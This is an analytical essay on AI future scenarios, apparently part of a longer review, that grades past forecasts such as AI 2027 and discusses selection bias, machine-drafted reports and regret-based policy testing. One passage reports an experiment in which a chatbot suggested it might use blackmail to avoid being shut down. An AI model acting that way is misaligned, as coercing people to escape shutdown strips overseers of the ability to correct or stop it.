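Climate modellers can also rely on physics, and AI researchers have no equivalent. From a given level of emissions, climate modellers can estimate warming within a range that the field broadly accepts. Karger and colleagues found that economists who agree on how capable AI will be still disagree widely about its effect on growth. Climate scenarios can leave out the damage from warming, and modellers can correct for its effect on emissions later. But a shared set of AI scenarios that left out AI's effect on AI research would omit the question people most want to study, because that feedback separates a takeoff from steady progress.

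Another obstacle is how slowly climate scenarios are produced. The designers of the new set first met in June 2023, and modelling centres began their runs in spring 2026. That delay is tolerable because emissions change slowly, and van Vuuren and colleagues expect their seven scenarios to stay fairly close together until 2030. If AI time horizons doubled every seven months, they would grow about 25-fold over the same interval. A set of AI scenarios would need to be revised much more often, which would make older studies harder to compare with newer ones.

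Someone would have to revise a shared set of AI scenarios as forecasts change. CMIP has a steering committee, an advisory group of more than 80 people and public reviews, and it still took years for the field to stop calling RCP8.5 business as usual. No official body does this work for AI. Without one, an extreme or unduly calm scenario could become standard in hundreds of studies before anyone was responsible for replacing it. Whoever publishes the set could reduce this risk by stating next to each scenario's name where it falls in the range of published forecasts, so that researchers using its numbers would also see how extreme it is.

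## How earlier AI scenarios compare with what happened

Climate researchers needed more than a decade of emissions data to agree that RCP8.5 was implausible. AI scenarios can be checked much sooner because they describe nearer dates. As of December 2026, nearly all of the period covered by Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay has passed, as have the first twenty months of *AI 2027*. Comparing a scenario with events still takes judgement, and two graders can reach different results from the same text.

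### How to score a story

To grade a scenario, an evaluator first has to turn its prose into a list of claims. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) did this for three of the years in Kokotajlo's essay, and included vague claims such as "the hype is building". The evaluator also had a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, extract claims, and accepted 23 of the 29 it found. One of its errors was to merge several claims about the size, cost and training time of the largest models into one. How a grader divides the text affects the score, because one wrong part makes a merged claim fail, even if the other parts would have earned credit as separate claims.

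The evaluator scored each claim from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty, where 1 means people already knew it and 5 means there was no trend to extrapolate from. Multiplying the two scores gives a correct claim 2 points if it was obvious and 10 if it was prescient. Without weighting for difficulty, a writer can raise a story's score by adding safe statements.

Vague predictions are hard to grade because one event can match several passages. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws on its own. FutureSearch matched this to a passage in *AI 2027* set in late 2025, in which learning to code also makes OpenBrain's model a good hacker. An independent tracker of 53 predictions from the scenario matched it to a later model, which appears in early 2027. Depending on the match, the event came either several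 months late or most of a year early. Graders can prevent this by writing down, before the predicted date, what would count as fulfilling the prediction.

Some claims also depend on others. In *AI 2027*, China steals the leading company's best model early in 2027. If that model arrives a year late, the theft can't happen on time either, and marking both as misses counts one delay twice. A fairer test is whether the theft comes as soon after the model as it does in the story.

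The *pace multiplier* deals with delays more generally. It measures how fast events are moving relative to the story:

pace multiplier = time the story allowed ÷ time it really took

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the story, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that value in October. Dividing the predicted two months by the actual six gives a multiplier of about 0.33. Because the period is so short, the multiplier depends heavily on the exact dates used. Counting from 3 April to the end of June and the start of October gives 0.49, while counting to the start of June and the end of October gives 0.28. The *AI 2027* team's own figure was 0.44.

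If the world hasn't reached the level a scenario depicts, a grader can compare the actual gain with the depicted one. In *AI 2027*, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rises from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5 per cent. Dividing the actual gain of 2.5 points by the depicted gain of 13 gives a multiplier of 0.19.

Forecasters can also use a pace multiplier to revise a scenario's dates. The takeoff in *AI 2027* runs from the start to the end of 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the depicted pace, those figures become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This assumes that the pace stays at 65 per cent. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) did the same calculation, then moved the start to mid-2028 and the end to mid-2030 because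 the team expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it he wrote that he expected the world to diverge quickly from his story, and he challenged anyone who later held this against him to produce an equally detailed story of their own from 2021. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with him year by year.

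| Year in the essay | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI revenue is high enough to repay training costs within about a year | Right |
| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10^25 calculations | Close: one 2024 model used about 3 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | The United States and China fight over chip restrictions | Right, but it began in 2022 |
| 2024 | New factories start to end the chip shortage | Wrong: the factories were late and the shortage got worse |
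| 2024 | Chatbots' growth slows and the hype fades | Wrong |
| 2024–2026 | AI propaganda helps split the internet into separate political camps | Mostly wrong |
| 2025 | Developers gain more from running models for longer, in teams, than from making them bigger | Largely right |
| 2025 | Training on games such as Diplomacy produces capable agents | Agents arrived, but from training on coding, maths and web research |
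| 2026 | AI assistants become common, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | Right, though the number of users was too low |

Of the 35 claims about 2022 to 2024, the evaluator judged 19 completely right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. Accuracy fell for later years, from 7 of 9 claims completely right for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The evaluator spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after discussing them with Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*. A stricter grader could easily score a few claims differently. But every claim marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, so the essay's errors came from making bold claims rather than from carelessness.

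The technical claims were more accurate than the social ones. Kokotajlo told Collier that he was probably wrong about propaganda, though he thinks outsiders can't measure its true extent. He had expected technology companies to keep taking political sides and to use AI to do it more effectively, but several became neutral or changed sides.

The mistake about games is more instructive. Kokotajlo reasoned that developers already knew how to train AI to play games and would simply add games to the training of language models. He overlooked the cost of processing video and how little money a chatbot that plays Minecraft would earn. He was therefore right about when useful agents would arrive but partly wrong about how they would be developed, and anyone who used the essay to decide which research to watch in 2025 would have watched the wrong research.

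It is hard to know how much of this essay's accuracy reflects skill, because people went back to it after it had turned out well. Many others wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and nobody has graded a representative sample of their stories. *AI 2027* is a fairer test of the same method, since millions of people had read it before most of its dates arrived.

### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The 165-page essay is mostly an argument from trends, with little plot. Aschenbrenner expected the computing power behind the best models to grow about threefold a year and better algorithms to multiply that gain by another three, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year. Growth has roughly matched this, and investment in data centres has exceeded his projections.

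His forecast of $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026 was too high. The highest estimate in March 2026 was about $60 billion. If revenue triples each year, it would grow from $60 billion to $100 billion in less than six months, so the forecast was only slightly early.

Aschenbrenner was more clearly wrong about open models. He expected them to fade as leading companies kept their methods secret, which would give the United States a lasting advantage. In mid-2026 the best models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen were only about three to six months behind the leading American ones and much cheaper. The very best models did stay proprietary, and a defender could say he meant only that. But his case for guarding AI companies like military sites depends on the broader prediction, because secrecy is worth less if rivals catch up within months.

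Two of his largest claims are still open: that AI will be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that the US government will start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

### *AI 2027* up to the summer of 2026

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its scenario with the events of 2025 and estimated that overall progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario depicted. It thought most of the scenario's qualitative claims were on schedule.

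| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months between top US companies |
| Time horizons at 80 per cent success | Path to a superhuman coder in March 2027 | 1.04 times the pace of the model's path; 0.66 times the pace on the published graph |
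| How much AI speeds up AI software research | 1.9 times by the end of 2026 | Well behind by the end of 2025 |

There are two figures for time horizons because the team published a faulty graph, which critics found in 2025. Progress was a third slower than the curve the team published by mistake, but slightly ahead of a central path from its model. Readers who had seen only the graph would have wrongly concluded that progress was behind the model's forecast, even though the data on progress were accurate.

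The team could have reported a higher score. Seven of its 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which mostly grew as predicted. Averaging all 15 gives 75 per cent, with a median of 84. The team instead averaged by category, so that computing power counted only once, and reported the lower result. This is to its credit, but the choice of average can change the score by ten points or more.

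Claims without numbers are easier to get right. One long passage describes how companies train a model to follow a written specification, which the team conceded was already true in April 2025. Others were real predictions, such as that agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, and would struggle to attract ordinary users. An outsider might have graded some of these claims more harshly. For example, deployed chatbots in the story no longer behave as alarmingly as some did in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but the team listed this only as a potential counterexample because users had partly prompted it.

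The team's grade doesn't show whether a simpler method would have done as well. A survey of 421 forecasters that Epoch AI reviewed allows a rough comparison on revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024, and many of the forecasters expected AI revenue to grow two- to threefold in a year, which would have given OpenAI $11 billion to $16.5 billion. *AI 2027* forecast $18 billion, which was closer to the actual $20 billion, although its authors could use news from early 2025. On SWE-bench, *AI 2027* and the survey's median forecast were both too high. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88 per cent, and the best actual score was 80.9 per cent.

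Outside reviews in the spring of 2026 were broadly favourable. The independent tracker rated 27 of 53 predictions (51 per cent) as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. Excluding the 9 that can't yet be tested raises the success rate to 61 per cent, and excluding the emerging ones as well raises it to 87 per cent, so the rate depends mainly on how the grader counts unclear cases. The tracker's most useful finding is that predictions about security and government tended to come true earlier than those about capabilities.

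FutureSearch was struck by the same parallels. In the story, the US Defense Department begins contracting directly with the leading AI company in early 2026. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. In May 2027 of the story, people sympathetic to AI safety are sidelined or lose their jobs. In February 2026, the defence secretary declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the Pentagon's demands, though a judge later blocked the decision. This second match is loose, because the story concerns individuals and the government acted against a company. A grader who had fixed the criteria in April 2025 would probably not have counted it. FutureSearch acknowledged that a story is hard to score, since nobody can say how many of its details were right or how close they came.

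In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the story again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They put progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the story's pace, and Kokotajlo used 75 per cent for his own forecast. Not all of the rise from 65 per cent reflects faster progress, because the team also changed the list of predictions it graded. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor result on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly done well.

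The chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up well, but the one on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", had not. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and pours resources into them. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported no sign of this, although the story's estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind seemed roughly right. The largest error among the numerical predictions concerned public attention to AI, which hadn't risen at all in the survey the team used. These misses matter because the later plot depends on rivalry with China, and public pressure is one of the things that could stop the race.

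### The November 2026 update

For most of this time, the measure furthest behind the scenario was how much AI speeds up AI research. Part of the gap came from a revised estimate of the starting point. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI makes research 1.3 times as fast and predicts 1.5 times a year later. A year later, new evidence suggests the true figures were 1.1 at the start and 1.3 at the end. Measured from the original estimate of 1.3, there has been no progress, even though the speedup rose by the predicted 0.2. The AI Futures Project had similarly lowered its estimate for early 2025, so the low score on this measure exaggerated how slowly research was speeding up.

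The evidence changed on 5 November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that *AI 2027* reaches five months after the update's date. This measure had been the furthest behind the scenario and was now ahead of it. *AI 2027* had been published 19 months earlier, so events had covered 24 months of the story in 19, a pace multiplier of about 1.26.

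The team hadn't expected this, as its most aggressive forecast in August gave less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. In the update, all of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up, will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. In December 2025 their model had forecast a superhuman coder, a less demanding milestone, for late 2031. The original story may therefore prove more accurate than the more careful model that replaced its calculations, though partly for reasons that the team's own modelling got wrong.

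Outsiders can't fully check the evidence. Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) offers some. Anthropic may have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration without any help from AI. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that if the gain were even sevenfold, the company would rather dismiss 98 per cent of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trade-offs, their answers implied a gain of about 1.3 times, enough to speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 per cent. Tadepalli thinks the true effect is only a little larger than that. If so, progress on this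 measure is probably still behind what the scenario described.

Tadepalli also argues that evidence about AI research can't show how soon superintelligence would follow, because however good AI becomes at research, it might need data from other fields that is slow to collect. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline.

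Most of the predictions that have come true so far don't help settle whether takeoff will be fast. Until early 2027, *AI 2027* describes better agents, growing revenue and larger data centres, which many people who reject a fast takeoff also expected. The two sides' predictions start to differ once AI does much of the research, so METR's estimate matters more than the revenue figures, even though it is far less certain. The scenario places a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year, and it is too early to test either date.

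### Did events fall inside the range?

A pace multiplier makes no sense for a scenario set, because none of its scenarios is singled out as the expected one. A fairer method is a *range test*, which checks whether the real outcome for each uncertainty fell between the lowest and highest values in the set. Shell's scenarios of January 1973 failed on price, since oil soon cost far more than in any of them. *Global Trends 2040* can't be tested on the pace of AI, because its scenarios don't vary that pace. A set can pass just because its range is too wide for any outcome to fall outside it, so the grader should also check whether any single scenario resembles what happened.

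The OECD's scenarios run to 2030, so they cannot be fully judged for years. But one of them, Progress Stalls, keeps AI at about its late-2025 level, with a four-hour time horizon, and was already out of date when it appeared. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that abilities useful for AI research were still growing fast. A ministry that used Progress Stalls as its cautious case would be planning for AI weaker than what companies can already buy.

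Progress may also overtake the next scenario up, Progress Slows, ahead of schedule. That scenario has a horizon of 48 hours in mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April that Kokotajlo estimated a doubling time of four months. At that rate, going from four hours to 48 takes about 14 months, so the successors of a model at four hours in February 2026 would reach 48 hours by spring 2027, three years early. The real outcome would still fall within the OECD's range, but only because the two faster scenarios are so far above it.

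Britain's 2023 set of scenarios passes the range test so far. Its capability scores run from 1 to 5, and the rapid progress of 2026 falls within that range, although AI Disappoints now looks much less likely than it did when officials wrote it. The set does worse on resemblance. All five scenarios score either 1 or 5 for access, meaning that either a few companies control the best AI or nearly anyone can obtain it. In 2026 a few American companies led, and anyone could download models that were some months behind. That would be a middling access score, which is inside the range but far from every scenario. A civil servant who tested a policy against all five would not have tested it against a world where dangerous abilities reach the public after a short and fairly predictable delay. The 2026 set partly fixes this, since three of its five scenarios score 2 or 3 for access.

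## Which AI futures get written, by people and by language models

A range test can only cover scenarios that somebody has written. Writers choose which futures are worth writing about, and readers, journalists and officials choose which of the resulting scenarios to pass on. Both choices favour certain kinds of future, so the AI scenarios that most people know are a skewed sample of what could happen.

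### Who can afford to write one

A long scenario takes a lot of time and money. The AI Futures Project spent most of its working time for a year on *AI 2040*, and when the scenario came out, Kokotajlo was unsure whether the team would start another. In September 2025 the group reported a recent grant of $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, and another $3.05 million from private donors.

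The project had told potential donors that many influential people were barely paying attention to AGI and that society wasn't ready for it. Those beliefs are a strong motive to write, and stating them is a good way to raise money from people who agree. An economist who expects AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, has less reason to spend a year writing a story about it and would struggle to find a donor who thought the story urgent.

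Governments and institutes write for other reasons, and a scenario set needs contrast, so their sets do include slower futures. Plateau is one of the five trajectories in the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*. Sarma and colleagues, however, mention a slower future without developing it. They list several things that could bring on another "AI winter", including tighter credit, a shortage of computing power and a public backlash, but go no further than noting that long stagnation would turn attention from AGI dates to innovation policy and competitiveness. That is a fair choice in a report about forecasting AGI, but if every team makes it, stagnation scenarios will be less thorough than takeoff scenarios.

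### Futures that make a plot

A race between two companies gives a writer rivals, a deadline and a winner. It is much harder to build a story around a future in which hospitals adopt AI at different speeds, productivity rises a little faster than before, and the courts take ten years to settle who pays for mistakes.

*Europe 2031*, which eight AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors published in June 2026, shows how writers can turn a slow process into a story. Years of underinvestment in AI offer no obvious scenes, so the story follows Caroline, a European official who can't persuade her superiors to act. As Pearl (2026) recounts in *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, Caroline ends up bitter and dependent on a billionaire friend, while hackers using AI overrun Europe's defences and the EU comes close to collapse.

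In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Caudron proposes a different future, in which Europe and other middle powers stop chasing the most powerful models and concentrate on using AI well across the economy, which Caudron compares to a marathon. Caudron presented this future in an essay, and it would be hard to dramatise because a continent that gradually gets better at using software never reaches a moment when Caroline wins or loses.

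Pearl, who has written a book of hypothetical scenarios, argues that such writing starts from an apocalyptic ending and works backwards. The AI 2027 team says it did the opposite, writing forwards one period at a time. Writing forwards can also skew a story, because it tends to omit shocks that are each unlikely, as Lifland conceded. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest as examples. All three would delay AI, so a story that leaves them out has faster AI progress as well as less turmoil.

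A reader called Yitzi wrote the missing version, *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, in which all three shocks happen and takeoff is delayed until the next decade. This slower future is still full of events. The AI 2027 team considered an ending with longer timelines, to show that it wasn't confident of AGI by 2027. But the AI Futures Project thought new endings were less likely to become a priority than war games and a policy playbook, and its next big scenario was *AI 2040*.

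### How far AI 2027 travelled

Kokotajlo and colleagues report that within weeks of *AI 2027*'s release in April 2025, almost a million people had visited its website and an interview with two of its authors had 166,000 views. Team members also appeared on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and on Glenn Beck's show, and gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI.

A video version of the story reached far more people. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, made it for about $50,000 plus some 450 hours of staff time, and expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. Chana Messinger (2025) reported in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos* that it had 8.9 million views by December. Messinger and Floyd (2026) reported in *New Video* that it had passed 10 million by March.

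These figures count visits and views, not people who read the scenario. By December viewers had spent about 1.4 million hours on the video, or between nine and ten minutes for each of its 8.9 million views. Many people who feel they know *AI 2027* have therefore seen only part of a summary of it. They may never have seen the footnote in which its authors gave median dates later than 2027.

The story also reached people in power. Vice President Vance said he had read it, and its lead author, Kokotajlo, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. He put the chance of AI companies automating their whole research process by the end of 2028 at about 50 per cent (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He may have been invited for reasons other than the scenario, since he had also resigned from OpenAI and publicly criticised it.

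Britain's 2026 set of five AI scenarios, by contrast, is meant to spread through government departments. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), an article on Global Government Forum, a news site for officials, quotes the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, who wants departments to use the set as a "shared baseline" for planning. The set includes exercises, such as asking what a team would need to measure to know which future was approaching.

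There seem to be no public figures for how many people have read the British set, so nobody can compare the two audiences directly. Even if the set has few readers, a few hundred planners who test their budgets against the same five futures could matter more than several million viewers. But a voter or journalist is far more likely to have come across *AI 2027* than Slow Burn.

### What people pass on

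The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) recounts a story that Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told an audience of fellow creators. He had made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down, but few people watched it. He then found another detail in Anthropic's paper and replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and the video reached 10 million views. This is one case and not a controlled test, but the video was the same and the main change was its title.

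Money also affects what people see. The videos on the British campaign group ControlAI's own channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single video it paid another channel to co-produce drew 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects of this kind and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the other side also has money, through political committees that are backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump and that accuse AI safety groups of holding back American progress.

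Timing also helps a scenario attract attention. According to Caudron, *Europe 2031* appeared one day before Washington cut off European access to Anthropic's latest models, and within days it was among the most discussed papers of the year. The *Guardian* reported that members of the European Parliament had read it and that it had informed unofficial talks between Britain and Germany. Pearl finds this alarming and also points to the fall in share prices after the firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a story about mass white-collar unemployment.

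AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* suggests that politicians and journalists found the danger of extinction easier to relate to than statistical bias in software. This is a guess, and the public may not share the preference. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI, below job losses and harm to relationships, though they may still watch a video about AI murdering someone.

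### How the sample misleads

Suppose 100 of 1,000 equally likely futures are dramatic. Writers turn 30 per cent of the dramatic futures and 10 per cent of the others into scenarios. Of those scenarios, 30 per cent of the dramatic ones and 10 per cent of the others find a wide audience.

| | Dramatic | Other | Dramatic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible futures | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Futures that somebody writes up | 30 | 90 | 25% |
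| Scenarios that many people read | 9 | 9 | 50% |

If a dramatic future is three times as likely to be written about as an undramatic one, and three times as likely to spread once written, it is nine times as likely to reach a reader. If its real chance of happening is one in ten, someone who judges the odds by the stories in circulation would put it at one in two. This mistake would occur even if every story were sober and no reader were swayed by vivid detail.

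The reader also gets a poor idea of the range of futures. Nine widely read stories cover 9 per cent of the dramatic futures, but the other nine cover only 1 per cent of the undramatic ones, so whole types of undramatic future may have no well-known story.

If *r* is how many times more likely a dramatic future is to reach a reader than an undramatic one, dividing the odds by *r* corrects for the difference. In the example, even odds divided by nine give odds of one to nine, or a probability of 10 per cent. Nobody knows the value of *r* for AI scenarios. It may be less than one in some places, since a consultancy that sells AI projects would rather show its clients a manageable, profitable transition than a collapse.

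Official scenario sets don't show how likely each future is either. Experts chose Britain's 2023 scenarios for variety and usefulness, so the share of bleak futures among them isn't evidence of how likely a bleak future is. An official set can give a better idea of the range of possible futures if its writers looked for ones that nobody was talking about.

### The futures that critics miss

Some critics of *AI 2027* wanted a future between stagnation and explosion. Anton Leicht argued that AI progress will tend to slow itself as AI becomes more important, because nimble start-ups turn into corporate suppliers, chips go to serving customers instead of running experiments, and the public grows hostile. Kokotajlo and colleagues accepted that these effects are real but expected the intelligence explosion to take only about a year, mostly out of public view, which would be too short for the effects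 to matter. Leicht had anticipated this reply, arguing that investors and governments will pay for the next stage only if they see the last one succeed in public. Which of the two futures is more likely therefore depends partly on how long AI companies can raise money with private demonstrations.

Another critic, Max Harms, doubted that one American company would lead the field and that China would clearly fall behind. Events have so far supported him on the first point, as the team's own grading of 2025 showed.

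Most of the well-known scenarios also take place in Washington, Beijing or Europe. Lee and Chen's *AI 2041*, which includes a story about a family in Mumbai, is an exception. Janet Oganah, a Kenyan-born video creator who attended the Berkeley event where Spartz spoke, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that being in San Francisco made her notice who was not in the room. *AI 2027* would be little help to a finance minister in Nairobi who wanted to know what happens if AI takes over the call-centre work that Kenya sells abroad, while other countries control the chips and the models.

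Futures in which institutions cope are also scarce, although the British office added the Augmented Growth scenario to make its second set more balanced. When a regulator quietly prevents an accident, a writer has no accident to describe. Officials could still learn from such a story, because it would have to explain what the regulator knew, when it knew it, and which powers it used.

People usually defend dramatic futures by arguing that the stakes justify attention, however unlikely those futures are. Sarma and colleagues warn planners against settling on comfortable futures that merely seem probable. They add that preparing for a harder scenario often produces tools that also work in an easier one. This is true of some tools, such as the capacity to test AI systems. But plans for superintelligence don't cover the problems that a plateau in AI progress would bring, such as half-built data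 centres and the debts of the companies that ordered them.

The defence is also about how much attention a future should get, whereas the error in the table is about how likely people think it is. A planner can spend half their time on dramatic futures because the stakes are high and still give them a 10 per cent chance.

### Language models as writers and critics

Language models greatly reduce the work of writing a scenario, which could weaken the first kind of selection. A hospital planner can ask a model to list fifty driving forces that might affect hospitals by 2032, group them, and write a storyline for any combination of outcomes. The model can also check the draft for contradictions and list objections that a nurse or an insurer might make. Answers to narrow requests are easier to check. If the planner asks how soon each event could follow the one before it, a colleague can dispute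 the answers one by one.

There is little direct evidence on whether models write better or more varied scenarios than experts do. The closest results come from studies of fiction, open-ended questions and forecasting. In an experiment published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, some of them with ideas from OpenAI's GPT-4. Readers found the stories with AI ideas more creative on average, but those stories were more similar to one another.

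Different models also tend to produce the same ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". A planner who asks several models for driving forces may likewise get similar lists and mistake the agreement for confirmation.

The results for forecasting are more encouraging. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) cites a finding that people's forecasts became 23 per cent more accurate when a language model assisted them, without becoming less diverse, though it notes that other studies suggest more modest expectations. Those forecasters were answering questions that somebody else had chosen, whereas a scenario team has to choose its own, and a model's usual ideas could narrow the discussion before the team makes any estimates.

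Models also learn from text already filtered by both kinds of selection. Their training data probably contain *AI 2027* and a great deal of commentary on it, but much less about AI in Nairobi's call centres. A model asked for an AI scenario without further instructions may well write another race between the United States and China.

### RAND's machine-drafted report

Sarma and colleagues give an unusually full account of how language models can help with this kind of work. Their report reviews forecasts and scenarios about AGI and contains no new ones, but models drafted most of its prose. Between October and December 2025, the lead researcher supplied outlines, which GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, later joined by Claude Opus 4.5, turned into drafts. Over dozens of rounds, the team pointed out specific faults and the models proposed changes. Each co-author then separately checked every reference.

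The checks were necessary because the models cited papers that didn't exist, misattributed quotations, confused distinct concepts and made sources sound more certain than they were. The team saw no sign that these mistakes biased the analysis in one direction, but it watched for blind spots the models might share.

Shared blind spots are harder to catch than bad citations, because a future that none of the models mentions leaves nothing on the page to check. Using several models helps less than it seems to. If *n* models make equally large errors and any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their estimates reduces the error as much as averaging

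n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones would. With three models and an invented correlation of 0.8, that is 3 ÷ 2.6, or about 1.15. The second and third models together add little. In RAND's case people made the substantive decisions, so they presumably also chose to leave stagnation undeveloped.

One remedy is to choose the futures at random instead of letting the model choose them. An analyst could draw twenty combinations from those left after a morphological analysis and have a model write up each one at the same length, so that dull combinations have the same chance as exciting ones. The analyst would still have to check the write-ups for stock characters and familiar turning points. Random selection also wouldn't change what people choose to read, so a ministry that wanted its staff to consider the duller futures might have to assign them.

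## Do scenarios improve decisions?

Reading about a wider range of futures, including dull ones, helps a government only if it changes what the government does. The usual way to connect scenarios with decisions is a stress test, which checks how a policy would perform in each scenario. Global Government Forum lists the questions the British office gives departments for this test. Officials ask how they would meet their objectives in each scenario, where their plan would fail, and which changes would help in several scenarios. They then separate the changes they can make now from those that depend on other people.

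Scenarios can be used to test a plan to retrain office workers who lose their jobs to AI. In Augmented Growth, companies are expanding, so most retrained workers could find jobs. In Transformation Economy, only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, so the plan would fail unless it also supported the rest. In Slow Burn, few people would need retraining, and a large programme would waste money. The plan therefore needs a budget that can grow with unemployment, and officials could arrange that now.

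### A regret table

Planners choosing between several policies can compare them in a regret table. *Regret* is the difference between a policy's result in a scenario and the best result any of the policies would have achieved in that scenario. One common rule, which doesn't require probabilities for the scenarios, is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

The example below applies the rule to the OECD's four scenarios and three AI policies. One policy is to introduce strict safety rules early, and another is to wait. The third is to build capacity, such as expert staff and testing laboratories, and to set triggers (events that would make the government reconsider its approach). The scores are invented and run from 0 to 10, with regrets in brackets.

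| Policy | Progress stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early strict rules | 4 (5) | 5 (2) | 7 (0) | 8 (0) | 5 |
| Waiting | 9 (0) | 7 (0) | 4 (3) | 0 (8) | 8 |
| Capacity and triggers | 7 (2) | 7 (0) | 6 (1) | 6 (2) | 2 |

If progress stalls, strict rules score 4 and waiting scores 9, so choosing strict rules carries a regret of 5. Strict rules score low in this case because, according to Sarma and colleagues, premature regulation imposes compliance costs that favour large companies, creates barriers to open-source development, and prevents some research. Waiting scores 0 if progress accelerates, because the government then has neither rules nor the staff to write them.

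Building capacity is the most robust choice, with a maximum regret of 2. But it is never the single best policy in any scenario. Waiting does at least as well in the two slower scenarios, and strict rules do better in the two faster ones. A planner who prepared only for the most likely scenario would therefore have little reason to build capacity.

Reasonable changes to the example lead to a different answer.

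| Change | Largest regret: strict rules | Waiting | Capacity and triggers | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | 2 | Capacity and triggers |
| The government reacts too late to its triggers, so capacity scores 2 if progress accelerates | 5 | 8 | 6 | Strict rules |
| Each point counts three times as much if progress accelerates | 5 | 24 | 6 | Strict rules |
| The planner leaves out the stalled scenario | 2 | 8 | 2 | Tie |

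Tripling the stakes is defensible if fast progress could do permanent harm. Leaving out the stalled scenario is also defensible, because AI has already passed the level it describes. But the decision rule ignores likelihood. Someone confident that progress won't slow down should choose strict rules, which score higher than building capacity in both of the remaining scenarios. Officials who disagree about a policy can at least use such a table to see whether they disagree about the scores, the stakes or the odds.

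### Testing a strategy in thousands of futures

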